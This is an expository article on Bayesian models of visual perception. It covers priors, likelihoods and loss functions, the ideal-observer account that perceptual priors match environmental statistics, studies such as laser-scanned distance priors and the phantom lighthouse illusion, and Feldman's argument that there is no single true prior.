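# Bayesian Models of Visual Perception and the Assumption That the Brain's Model Matches the World

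## How one image can have many causes, and how Bayes' rule chooses among them

Bayesian models of visual perception describe mathematically how people and animals estimate what is around them from the light entering their eyes. The image on the retina isn't enough to determine what produced it, so the observer has to combine it with expectations about what the surroundings usually contain. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how to combine them. Vision scientists use these models to explain both why people mostly see correctly and why they see particular illusions. The most common version also assumes that the observer's expectations are accurate, but the mathematics works the same way whether or not they are.

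### Why the image does not settle the scene

The eye projects a three-dimensional scene onto a two-dimensional surface, and the projection discards depth. Size and distance show the consequence most simply. An object of width w at distance D casts an image of width

x = l × w / D

where l is the length of the eye from the pupil to the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action*, apply the equation to a driver who follows another car through darkness or fog and has little to go on except the size of its image. Only the ratio of width to distance affects that size. A real car 1.8 metres wide at 18 metres and a toy car 18 centimetres wide at 1.8 metres have the same ratio, one tenth, and so cast images of the same width, as do infinitely many other pairs. A thumb at arm's length can cover a mountain for the same reason.

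Shading is also ambiguous. A flat grey disc whose brightness fades evenly from light at the top to dark at the bottom looks like a bump to most people. A bump lit from above would produce this image, because its upper half faces the light. A dent lit from below would produce the same image, because the upper half of a dent faces downward. In Michael Bach's online demonstration *Shape from shading*, the reader can rotate a set of such discs, and after half a turn the bumps look like dents. The American scientist David Rittenhouse discussed the effect as early as 1786.

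An image of this kind allows at least two readings. *Bayesian models of object perception* (Kersten and Yuille, 2003) describes the bas-relief ambiguity, which allows a continuous range of them. A face with flattened relief and a face with exaggerated relief can produce identical images if the light strikes each at a suitable angle and the skin is uniformly matte. An image can also leave a surface's shade of grey ambiguous, since dark paper in sunlight and white paper in dim light can send the same amount of light to the eye. *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak* (Morgenstern, Murray and Harris, 2011) makes the general point that every image is compatible with infinitely many arrangements of shapes, surface colours and light sources.

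### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Some vocabulary makes the problem exact. The scene, S, is the state of affairs outside the observer that produced the image: shapes, distances, motions, lighting. The prior, p(S), is the probability that the observer gives to each possible scene before taking the current image into account. The likelihood, p(I | S), is how probable the image I would be under each possible scene; the image stays fixed and the scene varies. The posterior, p(S | I), is the probability of each scene once the observer has combined the two. Bayes' rule connects them:

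p(S | I) = p(I | S) × p(S) / p(I)

The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by a constant, p(I), which is the sum of that product over every scene under consideration. Because p(I) is the same for each scene, it doesn't affect their ranking. It only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Newcomers misread the likelihood more often than any other term. It measures how probable the image is given a scene, not how probable the scene is, and the likelihoods of different scenes need not add up to one. Ma and colleagues give the example of professional basketball players, most of whom are tall, although most tall people are not professional players. Similarly, a toy car close by would account perfectly for the image on a driver's retina but would still be a poor guess on a motorway. Likelihoods also depend on the observer's knowledge, since treating a shiny floor as evidence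 of water requires at least an implicit grasp that wet surfaces reflect more light. The prior and the likelihood together make up the observer's generative model, a set of assumptions about which scenes occur and how they produce images, which the observer can use without conscious arithmetic.

Suppose an observer sees the shaded disc, which is bright at the top. The observer believes that light comes from above with probability 0.8 (a number invented for this example) and from below with probability 0.2, that bumps and dents are equally common, and that shape and lighting are independent. The prior probability of each combination of shape and lighting is then the product of their separate probabilities.

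| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The image rules out two of the four scenes and fits the other two equally well, so the bump gets 0.8 only because the observer gave 0.8 to light from above. With the disc upside down, the same sums give 0.8 to the dent. For the original image, the observer would favor a dent only if they believed dents to be more than four times as common as bumps.

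Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009), in *Where is the light?*, used a fuller version of this calculation to infer people's priors from their answers. Their observers judged whether part of a shaded figure was convex or concave, and each image was consistent with exactly two light directions, 180 degrees apart. The posterior for "convex" was therefore proportional to the prior for convex shapes times the prior for light from one of those two directions. The estimated prior probability of a concave shape was between 0.49 and 0.51 for every observer, so the assumption that bumps and dents are equally common plausibly describes those people's beliefs. The lighting prior peaked above and to the left, a bias that Mamassian and Goutcher (2001) had already reported in *Prior knowledge on the illumination position*. How well this prior matches real lighting has to be measured separately.

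### A prior and a noisy measurement

Position, speed, slant and distance vary continuously, so the observer needs a curve of probabilities over their possible values. Suppose a faint light flashes somewhere to the left or right of straight ahead, which we call 0 degrees. From experience, the observer expects such flashes near straight ahead, so the prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean 0 degrees and standard deviation 10 degrees. The visual system registers this flash at 20 degrees to the right, but the measurement is noisy. Repeated flashes at the same place would give readings scattered around it with a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

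For a flash at position s, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(20 − s)² / (2 × 5²)) and the prior to exp(−s² / (2 × 10²)). The product of two Gaussians is, after rescaling, another Gaussian, with its peak where the slopes of the two exponents cancel:

(20 − s) / 25 = s / 100

which gives s = 16. The general formula, as Ma and colleagues write it, uses precision, which is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). With J for the precision of the measurement x, and Jₛ for the precision of a prior with mean μ,

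estimate = (J × x + Jₛ × μ) / (J + Jₛ)

Here J is 1/25 = 0.04 and Jₛ is 1/100 = 0.01, so the estimate is (0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 16. This is a weighted average, with four fifths of the weight on the measurement and one fifth on the prior. The precisions add, so the posterior has precision 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 degrees. It is narrower than both the prior and the likelihood because it combines the information in both.

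Changing the noise while keeping the reading at 20 degrees shows how the balance shifts.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on the measurement | Estimate | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.96 | 19.2° | 2.0° |
| 5° | 0.80 | 16° | 4.5° |
| 10° | 0.50 | 10° | 7.1° |
| 20° | 0.20 | 4° | 8.9° |

As the measurement gets noisier, the estimate moves toward the prior mean, and if the measurement carries no information, the observer has only the prior. Bayesian accounts of illusion rely heavily on this trade-off. In 2002 Weiss and colleagues combined a prior for slow motion with local motion signals, each weighted by its reliability. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, by Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, reports that this model accounted for a wide range of results on human motion perception with a single free parameter.

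The estimates have a bias, which is the average difference between what the observer perceives and what is physically there. If the light is at 20 degrees, the readings average 20 and the estimates average 16, so this observer misplaces such flashes by an average of 4 degrees toward the middle. But the estimates also scatter less than the readings, which reduces the typical error for the far more numerous flashes near the centre.

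### From posterior to percept

A posterior is a spread of probabilities, yet people generally see one thing at a time. Bayesian models bridge the gap with a loss function, L(a, s), which is the cost of settling on a when the truth is s. The observer chooses the a with the lowest expected cost, or risk:

R(a) = Σ L(a, s) × p(s | I)

where the sum runs over all scenes s. If every error costs the same, however small or large, the best choice is the most probable scene, the peak of the posterior. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the best choice is the average scene, the mean of the posterior. (Setting the derivative of the risk with respect to a to zero gives a equal to the mean.) If the cost grows in direct proportion to the error, the best choice is the median.

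For the flash, these choices give the same estimate, since a Gaussian is symmetrical and its peak, mean and median all lie at 16. They give different estimates when the posterior is lopsided. Suppose the driver in the fog has a posterior over distance with a median of 20 metres and a long tail toward greater distances, so that the natural logarithm of distance follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The most probable distance is then 15.6 metres and the average distance is 22.7. Two drivers with the same eyes, image and prior would place the car about 7 metres apart if one chose the most probable distance and the other chose the average, because they penalize errors differently.

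Neither rule is always sensible. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, object to choosing the most probable value of a continuous quantity, because this amounts to penalising an infinitesimal error as heavily as an enormous one. Averaging can fail when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose the shaded disc is either a bump 1 centimetre high, with probability 0.8, or a dent 1 centimetre deep, with probability 0.2. The average is a bump 0.6 centimetres high, which the observer knows is impossible. Yet people sometimes make such compromises. Ma and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates lay closer to the mean of a two-peaked posterior than to its higher peak.

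Some mistakes can also be worse than others. If missing a dent is five times as bad as missing a bump, perhaps because the dent is a hole in the path, then choosing "bump" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and choosing "dent" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The observer does better to treat the disc as a dent while still believing that it is probably a bump. Which errors matter most also depends on the task. In *Vision* (2013), Kersten and Yuille give the example of picking up a ball, where reaching requires a good estimate of its distance and grasping requires a good estimate of its size, both from the same image.

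The rule for choosing a percept from the posterior can change what a model predicts, as a recent study of an illusion shows. Someone who stands with their back to a lighthouse at night sometimes sees the beams overhead as coming from another lighthouse far out in front. Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, explain this by underestimated distance. They argue that a small near light and a large far one are indistinguishable in the dark, so they make the likelihood flat and let the prior, built from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes, determine how far away each part of the beam seems. With the mean of the posterior as the percept, the model predicts that the phantom begins to appear when the observer is about 67 metres in front of a 30-metre lighthouse. When they replaced the mean with a rule that picks the distance with the most posterior probability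 in its neighbourhood, the model still predicted the illusion, but starting at 54 metres.

Some theorists drop the loss function and propose that a percept is a random draw from the posterior, an idea that Kersten and Yuille link to figures that flip between two appearances. On that view the disc would look like a bump about four times in five, whereas an observer who always chose the most probable scene would see a bump every time. Stone and colleagues add random variation to the comparison of the two posteriors, so their model's predictions fall between these. At the noise level they assumed for their human observers, a posterior of 0.8 would lead to the answer "bump" on about 98 per cent of trials. Predicting how often observers give each answer therefore requires an assumption beyond the posterior.

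### Noise and ambiguity

An observer can be uncertain because of sensory noise or ambiguity. Sensory noise is random variation in the signal, from scattered light or irregular neural firing, that makes the same scene produce slightly different measurements from moment to moment. Ambiguity means that several scenes could produce the same image, and it would remain even if the eyes were perfect.

Repeated observations distinguish the two cases. If the flash appears ten times in the same place, and the ten independent readings average 20 degrees, the precision of the evidence rises from 0.04 to 0.4 and the estimate from 16 to 19.5 degrees. With enough flashes, the estimate would come arbitrarily close to 20. But ten thousand looks at the shaded disc would leave the probability of a bump at 0.8. Only a different kind of evidence could change it, such as a cast shadow that reveals the direction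 of the light, or a view from the side.

Ambiguity can even produce bias with no noise at all. Ma and colleagues work this out for the driver, who measures the width of the image perfectly but does not know the width of the car ahead. Car width here is a nuisance variable, something that affects the image but is not what the observer wants to know. The driver considers every possible width, weighted by its prior probability, and averages over them. Under their assumptions (a lopsided prior for width like the one for distance above, and no expectation about distance), the result is

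perceived distance = true distance × median car width / actual car width

If a driver expects vehicles to be 1.8 metres wide, a truck 2.4 metres wide and 20 metres away will appear to be 15 metres away, and a car 1.5 metres wide at the same distance will appear to be 24 metres away. The driver doesn't expect any distance more than another, so both errors come entirely from the prior about width.

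In their 2013 chapter, Kersten and Yuille regard ambiguity as a more basic obstacle than noise. Signal detection theory, the mathematical theory of perceptual decisions developed in the 1950s, attributed errors to noise and bias inside the observer. But researchers who tried to make computers see, from the late 1960s on, found that the main difficulty was how little a local patch of an image implies about the world.

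### From Alhazen to the 1990s

The idea that seeing involves inference is much older than Bayes' rule. Ibn al-Haytham (965 to about 1040), the Arab scholar known in Europe as Alhazen, wrote that sight grasps familiar objects through their "defining features" and through "previous knowledge". Thomas Bayes's essay on probability appeared posthumously in 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later derived the same rule independently, but the inferential view of perception developed separately from their work. Its best-known advocate was the German physician and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the 1860s described perception as unconscious inference. Kersten and colleagues illustrate his reasoning with cylinders. A strongly curved cylinder seen from a high viewpoint and a flatter one seen from a low viewpoint can cast the same image, so the viewer must supply knowledge of scenes and of how images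 form. The formal version of this view came partly from computer vision. In 1976 David Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote an algorithm for matching the images of the two eyes. In hindsight, it minimised the sum of two terms, one for how well the matched points agreed and one for how smooth the resulting surface was. Later researchers showed that such terms correspond to a likelihood and a prior. By 1996 there was enough work of this kind for David Knill and Whitman Richards to edit a volume entitled *Perception as Bayesian Inference*, whose chapters used Bayes' rule as a common framework for problems as different as shape from texture, unusual viewpoints and the choice of a loss function.

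## The standard account: a visual system whose model fits its world

The standard account in vision science combines Bayes' rule with the claim that evolution and experience have given people a generative model that fits the places where they live. On this view, people mostly see well because the expectations they bring to an ambiguous image are mostly true.

### Why the model should fit

David Marr gave the view its best-known wording in *Vision* (1982). *Computational evolutionary perception* (Hoffman and Singh, 2012) collects his statements and those of later researchers to argue against them. Marr held that human vision usually delivers "a true description of what is there". He attributed exceptions, such as the stick that looks bent where it enters water, to conditions for which evolution had not equipped us. He said little about why natural selection would favour true descriptions,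 hinting only that they give an animal flexibility but require more computation and a larger brain. An animal that does many different things needs descriptions that can guide all of them, whereas a housefly, in Marr's view, gets by on a few quantities that steer its flight.

Wilson Geisler and Randy Diehl made the missing step explicit in 2002, when they wrote that perceptual estimates nearer the truth generally "have greater utility than those that are wide of the mark". Animals act on their estimates, and an animal whose prior matches the real frequencies of scenes will make smaller errors on average than it would with any other prior. If Geisler and Diehl are right, that animal should act more successfully and leave more descendants, and learning should also make its prior more accurate within its lifetime. Evolutionary modellers dispute whether selection favours accuracy this directly,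 but the rest of the argument is hard to fault.

Knill, Kersten and Yuille reach a similar conclusion in *A Bayesian formulation of visual perception*, the introduction to Knill and Richards's 1996 edited volume, by comparing vision with a communication system. The scene is the message, the laws of optics encode it as an image, and the visual system has to decode it. Engineers design transmitters and receivers together, and can add redundancy to the code to protect the message from noise. Human speech and hearing also evolved together. But light reflects off surfaces in the same way whether or not anyone is looking, so in vision only the receiver can adapt. Knill and colleagues therefore describe the evolution of a visual system as a process of coming to "match the structure of the world", and hold that the quality of perception depends on how good the match is.

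They also distinguish the true structure of the world, which determines how much an image could reveal to any observer, from the assumptions that human vision actually relies on. The standard account treats the two as matching. A researcher can use the assumptions alone to work out the kind of world in which people would be perfect judges of what they see, but finding out whether we live in that world takes separate measurements.

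### The ideal observer

Vision scientists call an observer ideal if its generative model is true of its environment and it computes the best possible estimate from that model. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* quotes Geisler's definition of an ideal observer as a hypothetical device that performs optimally "given the available information". Such an observer is not omniscient. It makes mistakes, including many on noisy or ambiguous images, but no other observer with the same images can do better on average.

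This makes the ideal observer a useful benchmark. Suppose a person judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the ideal observer is correct 72 per cent of the time, the person is using nearly all the information in the images, but if it is correct 100 per cent of the time, the person is wasting a great deal. In their 2003 review, Kersten and Yuille saw growing evidence that human vision comes close to the ideal in tasks that matter to people and under conditions like those of ordinary life.

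*Illusions, perception and Bayes* (Geisler and Kersten, 2002) uses the example of an elliptical image, which could come from an upright ellipse or a slanted circle. The paper's ideal observer expects surfaces to slope away at the top and shapes to be about as wide as they are tall, and it treats errors about slant as worse than errors about shape. When shown an ellipse on an upright card, it would tend to report a rounder shape leaning backwards. That report would be wrong, but the observer would still be the best judge of ellipses and circles in the world it was designed for.

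Geisler and Kersten think that many illusions are like this, including some that look like plain defects. For example, a thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move diagonally at low contrast and horizontally at high contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at any contrast. The model by Weiss and colleagues, which has a prior favoring slow motion and gives less weight to low-contrast images, reproduces the whole pattern. Geisler and Kersten concluded that human vision "may be closer to optimal than once believed". They also admitted that the slow-motion prior was an educated guess, and recommended that researchers measure such priors in natural scenes.

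### Five assumptions in one phrase

The claim that the model matches the world consists of five assumptions, and an observer can satisfy some of them but not others.

| Assumption | An observer who breaks it |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis space contains the true scene | Someone who can represent only rigid objects looks at a jellyfish |
| The prior equals the frequencies of scenes in the environment | Someone who expects bumps and dents equally often lives among dents |
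| The likelihood describes real optics and real sensory noise | Someone looks into a pond and assumes that light travels in a straight line from the fish to the eye |
| The loss rewards accuracy | A driver prefers to see cars as nearer than they are, because that is safer |
| The observer computes correctly | Someone gives the prior the same weight in fog as in sunshine |

When holders of the standard account call perception veridical, they usually mean that its estimates are accurate. The assumption about the hypothesis space is a separate one, that the observer's hypotheses can describe the world at all. Hoffman and Singh point out that Bayesian models of vision build in this assumption by using a single set of scenes both for the possible states of the world and for the observer's possible percepts. The truth is therefore always among the options, even when the observer misses it. Some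 models restrict the options further. Knill and colleagues mention models of how people see shape from motion that give non-rigid movement a prior probability of zero. No image can make these models infer non-rigid movement, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

Even its supporters qualify the last two assumptions. Geisler and Kersten suggest that the right loss function for a living creature is arguably one based on fitness. Accuracy then matters only insofar as it goes along with fitness, as Geisler and Diehl expect it to. The brain may also fall short of correct computation, because neurons respond at limited speed and over a limited range, and the same visual system has to perform many tasks. Weiss and colleagues found that their motion model fitted people's answers better once they added plausible neural constraints. Geisler and Kersten also accept that natural selection and learning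 sometimes settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best possible.

### What an illusion violates

The bent stick violates the assumption about the likelihood. People interpret the image as if light had reached them in a straight line, but light bends at the surface of water. A dent lit from below looks like a bump for a different reason. People expect light to come from above, which may be entirely correct about the environment as a whole but is wrong in this scene. Hoffman and Singh, though critics of the standard account, grant that no observer could avoid such failures, because someone can always arrange a situation in which an observer's assumptions are false.

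An illusion can even occur when all five assumptions hold. Take the earlier observer of faint flashes, whose prior spreads by 10 degrees around straight ahead and whose readings scatter by 5. The best estimate is 0.8 times the reading. If the flash is at s and the noise adds n, the error is

0.8 × (s + n) − s = 0.8n − 0.2s

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives a mean squared error of 0.64 × 25 + 0.04s², or 16 + 0.04s². The raw reading has a mean squared error of 25 wherever the flash is. At 20 degrees, where this observer has the 4-degree bias worked out earlier, the observer's mean squared error is 32, so the prior makes the estimate worse on average. The two errors are equal at 15 degrees. If the prior is right, about 87 per cent of flashes fall within 15 degrees of straight ahead, where the prior improves the estimate on average.

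In each of these cases the truth was among the observer's hypotheses, since people can certainly represent a straight stick, a dent or a light 20 degrees to the right. So the illusions give no reason to doubt the assumptions about the hypothesis space, the loss or the computation. But they don't support those assumptions either, because an observer with a poor prior or a strange loss function would also have illusions. To tell the observers apart, we need to know how much error each would make across a whole environment.

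### What a wrong prior costs

Ma and colleagues treat the process that produces the observations and the observer's beliefs about it as separate steps of a model, so a modeller can give the observer false beliefs and work out the consequences. For the flashes this takes one line. Averaging 16 + 0.04s² over all flashes replaces s² with the true variance of their positions, V, as long as they really do centre on straight ahead:

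mean squared error = 16 + 0.04V

The table compares this observer with one who assumes a broader prior, an ideal observer who knows the true spread, and one who relies only on the reading. Errors are in squared degrees.

| True standard deviation | Observer who assumes 10° | Observer who assumes 20° | Ideal observer | Raw reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 17.0 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10° | 20.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 25 |
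| 15° | 25.0 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 40° | 80.0 | 27.7 | 24.6 | 25 |

If the prior is right, it cuts the error from 25 to 20. If the flashes actually spread by 15 degrees, the prior is no better than the raw reading, and if they spread by 40 degrees, it more than triples the error. An observer who expects too much variation loses some of the prior's benefit but never does worse than the raw reading, while one who expects too little can do far worse. In general, a prior centred in the right place beats the raw reading if the true variance is less than twice the assumed variance plus the noise variance, which here is 2 × 100 + 25 = 225, the square of 15.

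Other mismatches also increase the error. If the flashes spread by 10 degrees, as expected, but centre on a point 15 degrees to the right, the error is 16 + 0.04 × (100 + 225) = 29, and the observer would do better without the prior. If the prior is right but the readings scatter by 10 degrees when the observer believes they scatter by 5, the error is 0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 100 = 68, compared with 50 for an observer who knows about the extra noise.

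Knill and colleagues give an example with separate categories. A sender picks a tetrahedron with probability 0.1, a pyramid with 0.3, a prism with 0.4 or a cube with 0.2, and the receiver learns only whether one face of it, chosen at random, is a triangle or a square. A receiver who knows the probabilities should answer "pyramid" to a triangle and "prism" to a square, and will be right 48 per cent of the time. One who thinks all four shapes are equally common will answer "tetrahedron" and "cube", and will be right 30 per cent of the time. If the signal reports the face correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the informed receiver should always answer "prism" and will be right 40 per cent of the time. The receiver who assumes equal probabilities will be right only 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking a shape at random. With the original signal, a receiver who has no concept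 of a prism but otherwise knows the probabilities would answer "pyramid" and "cube" and be right 44 per cent of the time, despite always misidentifying the most common shape, so a missing category can do less harm than a wrong prior.

The same arithmetic helps with a dispute about autism. Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed in 2012 that autistic people have broader priors than others and so see the world more as it physically is. Teufel, Subramaniam and Fletcher (2013), in *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception*, replied that this reverses the purpose of priors in Bayesian statistics, which is to make estimates more accurate by combining a noisy measurement with knowledge of what is usual. A broader prior would bring percepts closer to the sensory input, but not necessarily closer to the world, because the input is noisy and ambiguous. They explain illusions as the result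 of applying natural expectations to artificial displays, and argue that the same expectations make people more accurate outdoors. They add that later studies failed to replicate Pellicano and Burr's main evidence, the finding that autistic people are less susceptible to some illusions.

The table supports them for an observer in the environment where the prior developed, where the broader prior has an error of 22.5 and the matched one an error of 20. In a world that varies much more than expected, the broader prior has a much smaller error than the matched one, 27.7 against 80. Teufel and colleagues allow for this, saying that a prior reduces accuracy only if it differs systematically from the statistics of the current situation. The difference also has to be large. An observer who assumes 10 degrees when the truth is 12 has a systematically wrong prior but an error of only 21.8.

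Perception can be biased in natural scenes as well as in the laboratory. Kim and Burge, in *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, asked people to judge surface tilt, the direction in which a surface slopes away. The natural images were pairs of photographs, one for each eye, with the true orientation of the surface recorded at every pixel. People's estimates were precise and unbiased for artificial images but imprecise and strongly biased for natural ones. A Bayes-optimal model that used the statistics of natural scenes predicted the human bias. This fits the standard account well enough, because a matched prior minimises the typical error, and doing so requires a large bias when the image offers little information.

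### Distances measured with a laser

If a modeller adjusts a prior until its predictions are right, the success is weak evidence that the prior matches the environment. Measuring the environment first and then using the measurements to predict what people see is a stronger test. In the early 2000s Zhiyong Yang and Dale Purves, neurobiologists at Duke University, did this for distance. According to Duke Health's *Laser Measurements Reveal Biological Basis of Distance Perception* (2003), they scanned about a hundred scenes in a forest, on the university campus and inside its buildings, and recorded the distances to millions of points.

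Yang and Purves wanted to explain some oddities that researchers had known about for decades. In a dark room, people judge a lone object to be about 2 to 4 metres away. They judge two objects side by side to be equally far away. Judgments of distance also depend on how far an object is above or below eye level, and on dips and humps in the ground between it and the viewer. Yang and Purves found a counterpart for each of these in the scans. The average distance to a surface was 2 to 4 metres, so that would be a good guess for an observer with no other information. Judging side-by-side objects to be equally far away makes sense if neighbouring lines of sight often end on the same surface. In *A statistical explanation of visual space*, Yang and Purves report that the probability distribution of physical distances predicted perceived distance in a variety of circumstances.

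The main weakness of this evidence is that the effects were already known before the scans were used to explain them. It is also unclear what should count as the environment. A scanner records every direction within its view, whereas people look at some things much more than others, and a different mixture of forest and indoor scenes would presumably have given a different average. Even taken at face value, the result supports only one of the five assumptions, the one about the prior. For example, a person who sees a light 10 metres away in the dark as 3 metres away has a well-matched prior but a very inaccurate percept. Yang himself, in *Vision as a Fundamentally Statistical Machine* (2012), calls the framework that Marr's book strengthened "deeply misleading" because processing the image cannot by itself identify what produced it, and he denies that visual space is a direct map of physical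 space.

Kemp and colleagues predicted how far from a lighthouse an observer must stand to see the phantom lighthouse, which nobody had measured. In their outdoor scans, surfaces were farthest away at eye level and nearer at higher angles. An observer with this prior will judge the remote parts of a lighthouse beam, which may be kilometres away, to be a few tens of metres away. The far end of a rotating beam moves fastest, but a point that seems much closer than it is also seems to move more slowly. Kemp and colleagues propose that people take whichever end of the beam seems slower to be its source. At the foot of the lighthouse, the far end still seems faster, so there is no illusion. From 300 metres in front, the far end seems much slower, and a second lighthouse appears on the horizon. The predicted switch comes at 67 metres for the 30-metre lighthouse of the earlier example, and at 89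 metres for one 38 metres high.

A simpler explanation is that successive beams converge in the image because of perspective and viewers take the convergence literally. If so, the illusion should begin as soon as the viewer is in front of the lighthouse, since the beams converge in the image even from one metre away. Kemp and colleagues tested this with a virtual-reality headset that showed a rotating white cylinder in the dark, and analysed the answers of 30 participants. In one procedure, participants said whether the source of the beam was in front of or behind them, while the program moved the lighthouse nearer or farther according to their answers. The median switching point was 75 metres, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, given the data and the statistical model) of 51 to 95 metres. In the other, participants adjusted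 the distance themselves until the beam seemed to sweep horizontally overhead. The median was 112.5 metres and the interval 31 to 104 metres, or 67 to 153 without a few suspiciously small answers. Every interval contains 67 metres and excludes zero, which is strong evidence against the simpler explanation.

The model also predicts that a level beam will seem to bend down toward the ground, and participants had to tilt a beam about 10 degrees upward before it looked level. But the results did not support a further prediction, that a beam passing in front of the viewer at a constant depth will seem to bend toward the viewer. One procedure suggested that it did, with a median correction of 11.5 degrees, but the other showed an effect of 7.8 degrees in the opposite direction. Kemp and colleagues say that their model will be in serious trouble if a careful study with real beams also finds no effect.

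The 67-metre figure depends on the flat likelihood as well as the prior, which has no adjustable parameters. If the observer instead has a noisy but usable impression of distance, the switching point moves to 120 metres. The scanner also reached no farther than 120 metres, so the measured prior includes no greater distances. The participants differed widely from one another. Kemp and colleagues suggest that different people may have different priors, in which case they can't all have the one that matches the scans.

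The order of events weakens the test further. Kemp and colleagues designed the experiment and collected the data before they had the laser measurements. They had built a prior from artificial scenes, with rectangles of various sizes at various distances. It predicted a switching point of about 75 metres, so they announced in advance that the illusion would begin between 50 and 100 metres. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people underestimate great distances in the dark roughly as a Bayesian observer would. It is much weaker evidence that people's prior equals the measured frequencies, because the prior built from artificial scenes did just as well. Choosing between 67 and 75 metres would require locating the switching point to within a few metres, and the narrowest of these intervals is 44 metres wide.

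## The view that a prior is a belief, not a frequency

Kemp and colleagues had two priors for distance, one from laser scans and one from imaginary rectangles. A supporter of the standard account would have no doubt that the first is better, because the scans record how far away things really are. Jacob Feldman, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, thinks this misunderstands what a prior is. In *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* (2017) he argues that the idea of a true prior plays no part in traditional Bayesian philosophy, although cognitive scientists often attribute it to Bayesians.

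### No true prior to copy

People use the word "probability" in two ways. If it means frequency, then "light comes from above with probability 0.8" is a claim about scenes, and a large enough survey could refute it. If it means degree of belief, the same sentence describes how confident someone is. Traditional Bayesians take the second view, so they can assign probabilities to things that nobody can count, such as whether there was ever life on Mars. They require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another (the probabilities of light from above and light from below can't add up to 1.3) and to change with evidence according to Bayes' rule. These rules don't determine which probabilities a person starts with.

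Even someone who wants a prior to match frequencies has to decide which frequencies to use. For example, a surveyor could record the lighting in a thousand scenes and count those lit from below.

| | By day | By night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 of 600 | 7 of 100 | 7 of 700 |
| Indoors | 15 of 200 | 45 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| All | 15 of 800 | 52 of 200 | 67 of 1,000 |

An observer who knows nothing about a scene should assign a probability of 6.7 per cent to light coming from below. The probability should be 20 per cent for an observer who knows only that the scene is indoors, 26 per cent for one who knows only that it is night, and 45 per cent for one who knows both. All four could be looking at the same room, and all four probabilities match the survey's frequencies exactly. An observer who knew more could divide the hundred indoor night scenes further, perhaps by whether there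 is a lamp on the floor, and one who knew everything relevant would assign a probability of 0 or 1.

Feldman makes the general point with a mathematical framework he calls the observer lattice. He concludes that even if true probabilities exist, there is no objective way to find them, because observers with different information will inevitably have different estimates and no general procedure can determine which is right. Some pairs of observers can be ranked, since one who knows that it is night and indoors will predict better on average than one who knows only that it is night. But someone who knows only "night" and someone who knows only "indoors" each know something the other doesn't, so neither one's estimate can be used to correct the other's.

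The result of a survey also depends on what the surveyor counts. Whether bumps outnumber dents, for example, depends on whether a gravel path counts as one flat surface or ten thousand bumps. Scarfe and Hibbard (2025), in *A Bayesian model of distance perception from ocular convergence*, raise a similar problem about databases of distances measured with laser scanners. Researchers choose where to put the scanner, and usually keep it away from objects that would block its view. The nearest distances in the databases the paper lists are between about 1 and 3 metres. This leaves out most of what people handle, so a prior copied from one of these databases would be useless for a task like threading a needle.

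This is a good reason not to speak of the statistics of the environment as if there were only one set of them. It is a weaker reason to think that priors shouldn't match frequencies at all, because each of the four observers has a prior that matches the frequency among scenes that look the same given what that observer knows.

### Copying a small sample

In his other argument, published in 2013, Feldman grants that an environment has stable frequencies and considers what an observer should do with a limited sample. He thinks copying the sample is a mistake, which statisticians call overfitting. A model that reproduces the accidents of past data will predict new data badly.

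Suppose an observer has seen ten scenes, all lit from above. If the observer's prior copies these frequencies, light from below has a probability of 0, and no later evidence can raise it, as with the models that ruled out non-rigid movement. If the observer instead adds one imaginary scene of each kind before counting, the probability is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/12. A shadow that is 100 times as probable under light from below as under light from above would then change the odds of light from below from 1:11 to 100:11, which is a probability of 0.90.

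The imaginary scenes follow from Bayes' rule. Let f be the unknown frequency of light from below, and suppose that every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. The probability of ten scenes in a row with light from above is (1 − f)¹⁰. Averaging f with those weights gives

∫ f(1 − f)¹⁰ df / ∫ (1 − f)¹⁰ df = (1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12

Statisticians disagree about the starting assumption. *The Bayesian Sampler*, an article on how people judge probabilities, traces the uniform prior to Bayes and Laplace, and points out that an observer with no preference among values of f will have a preference among values of, say, f². Jeffreys' prior, a later alternative, avoids this problem. It is equivalent to adding half an imaginary scene of each kind, which gives an estimate of 1/22. Haldane's prior adds almost nothing, so the observer is back to copying the observed frequency.

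The usual defence of subjective priors also fails for an observer who gives light from below a probability of 0. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) summarises that defence as the claim that, under various conditions, people with different opinions converge on the truth as they share more evidence, as long as nobody's opinion is extreme. If two observers give light from below probabilities of 1/12 and 1/2, and both see ten independent clues that are each twice as probable under light from below, their probabilities rise to 0.989 and 0.999, while an observer who starts at 0 stays at 0. The shaded disc alone can't produce this convergence, because it doesn't favour one scene over another.

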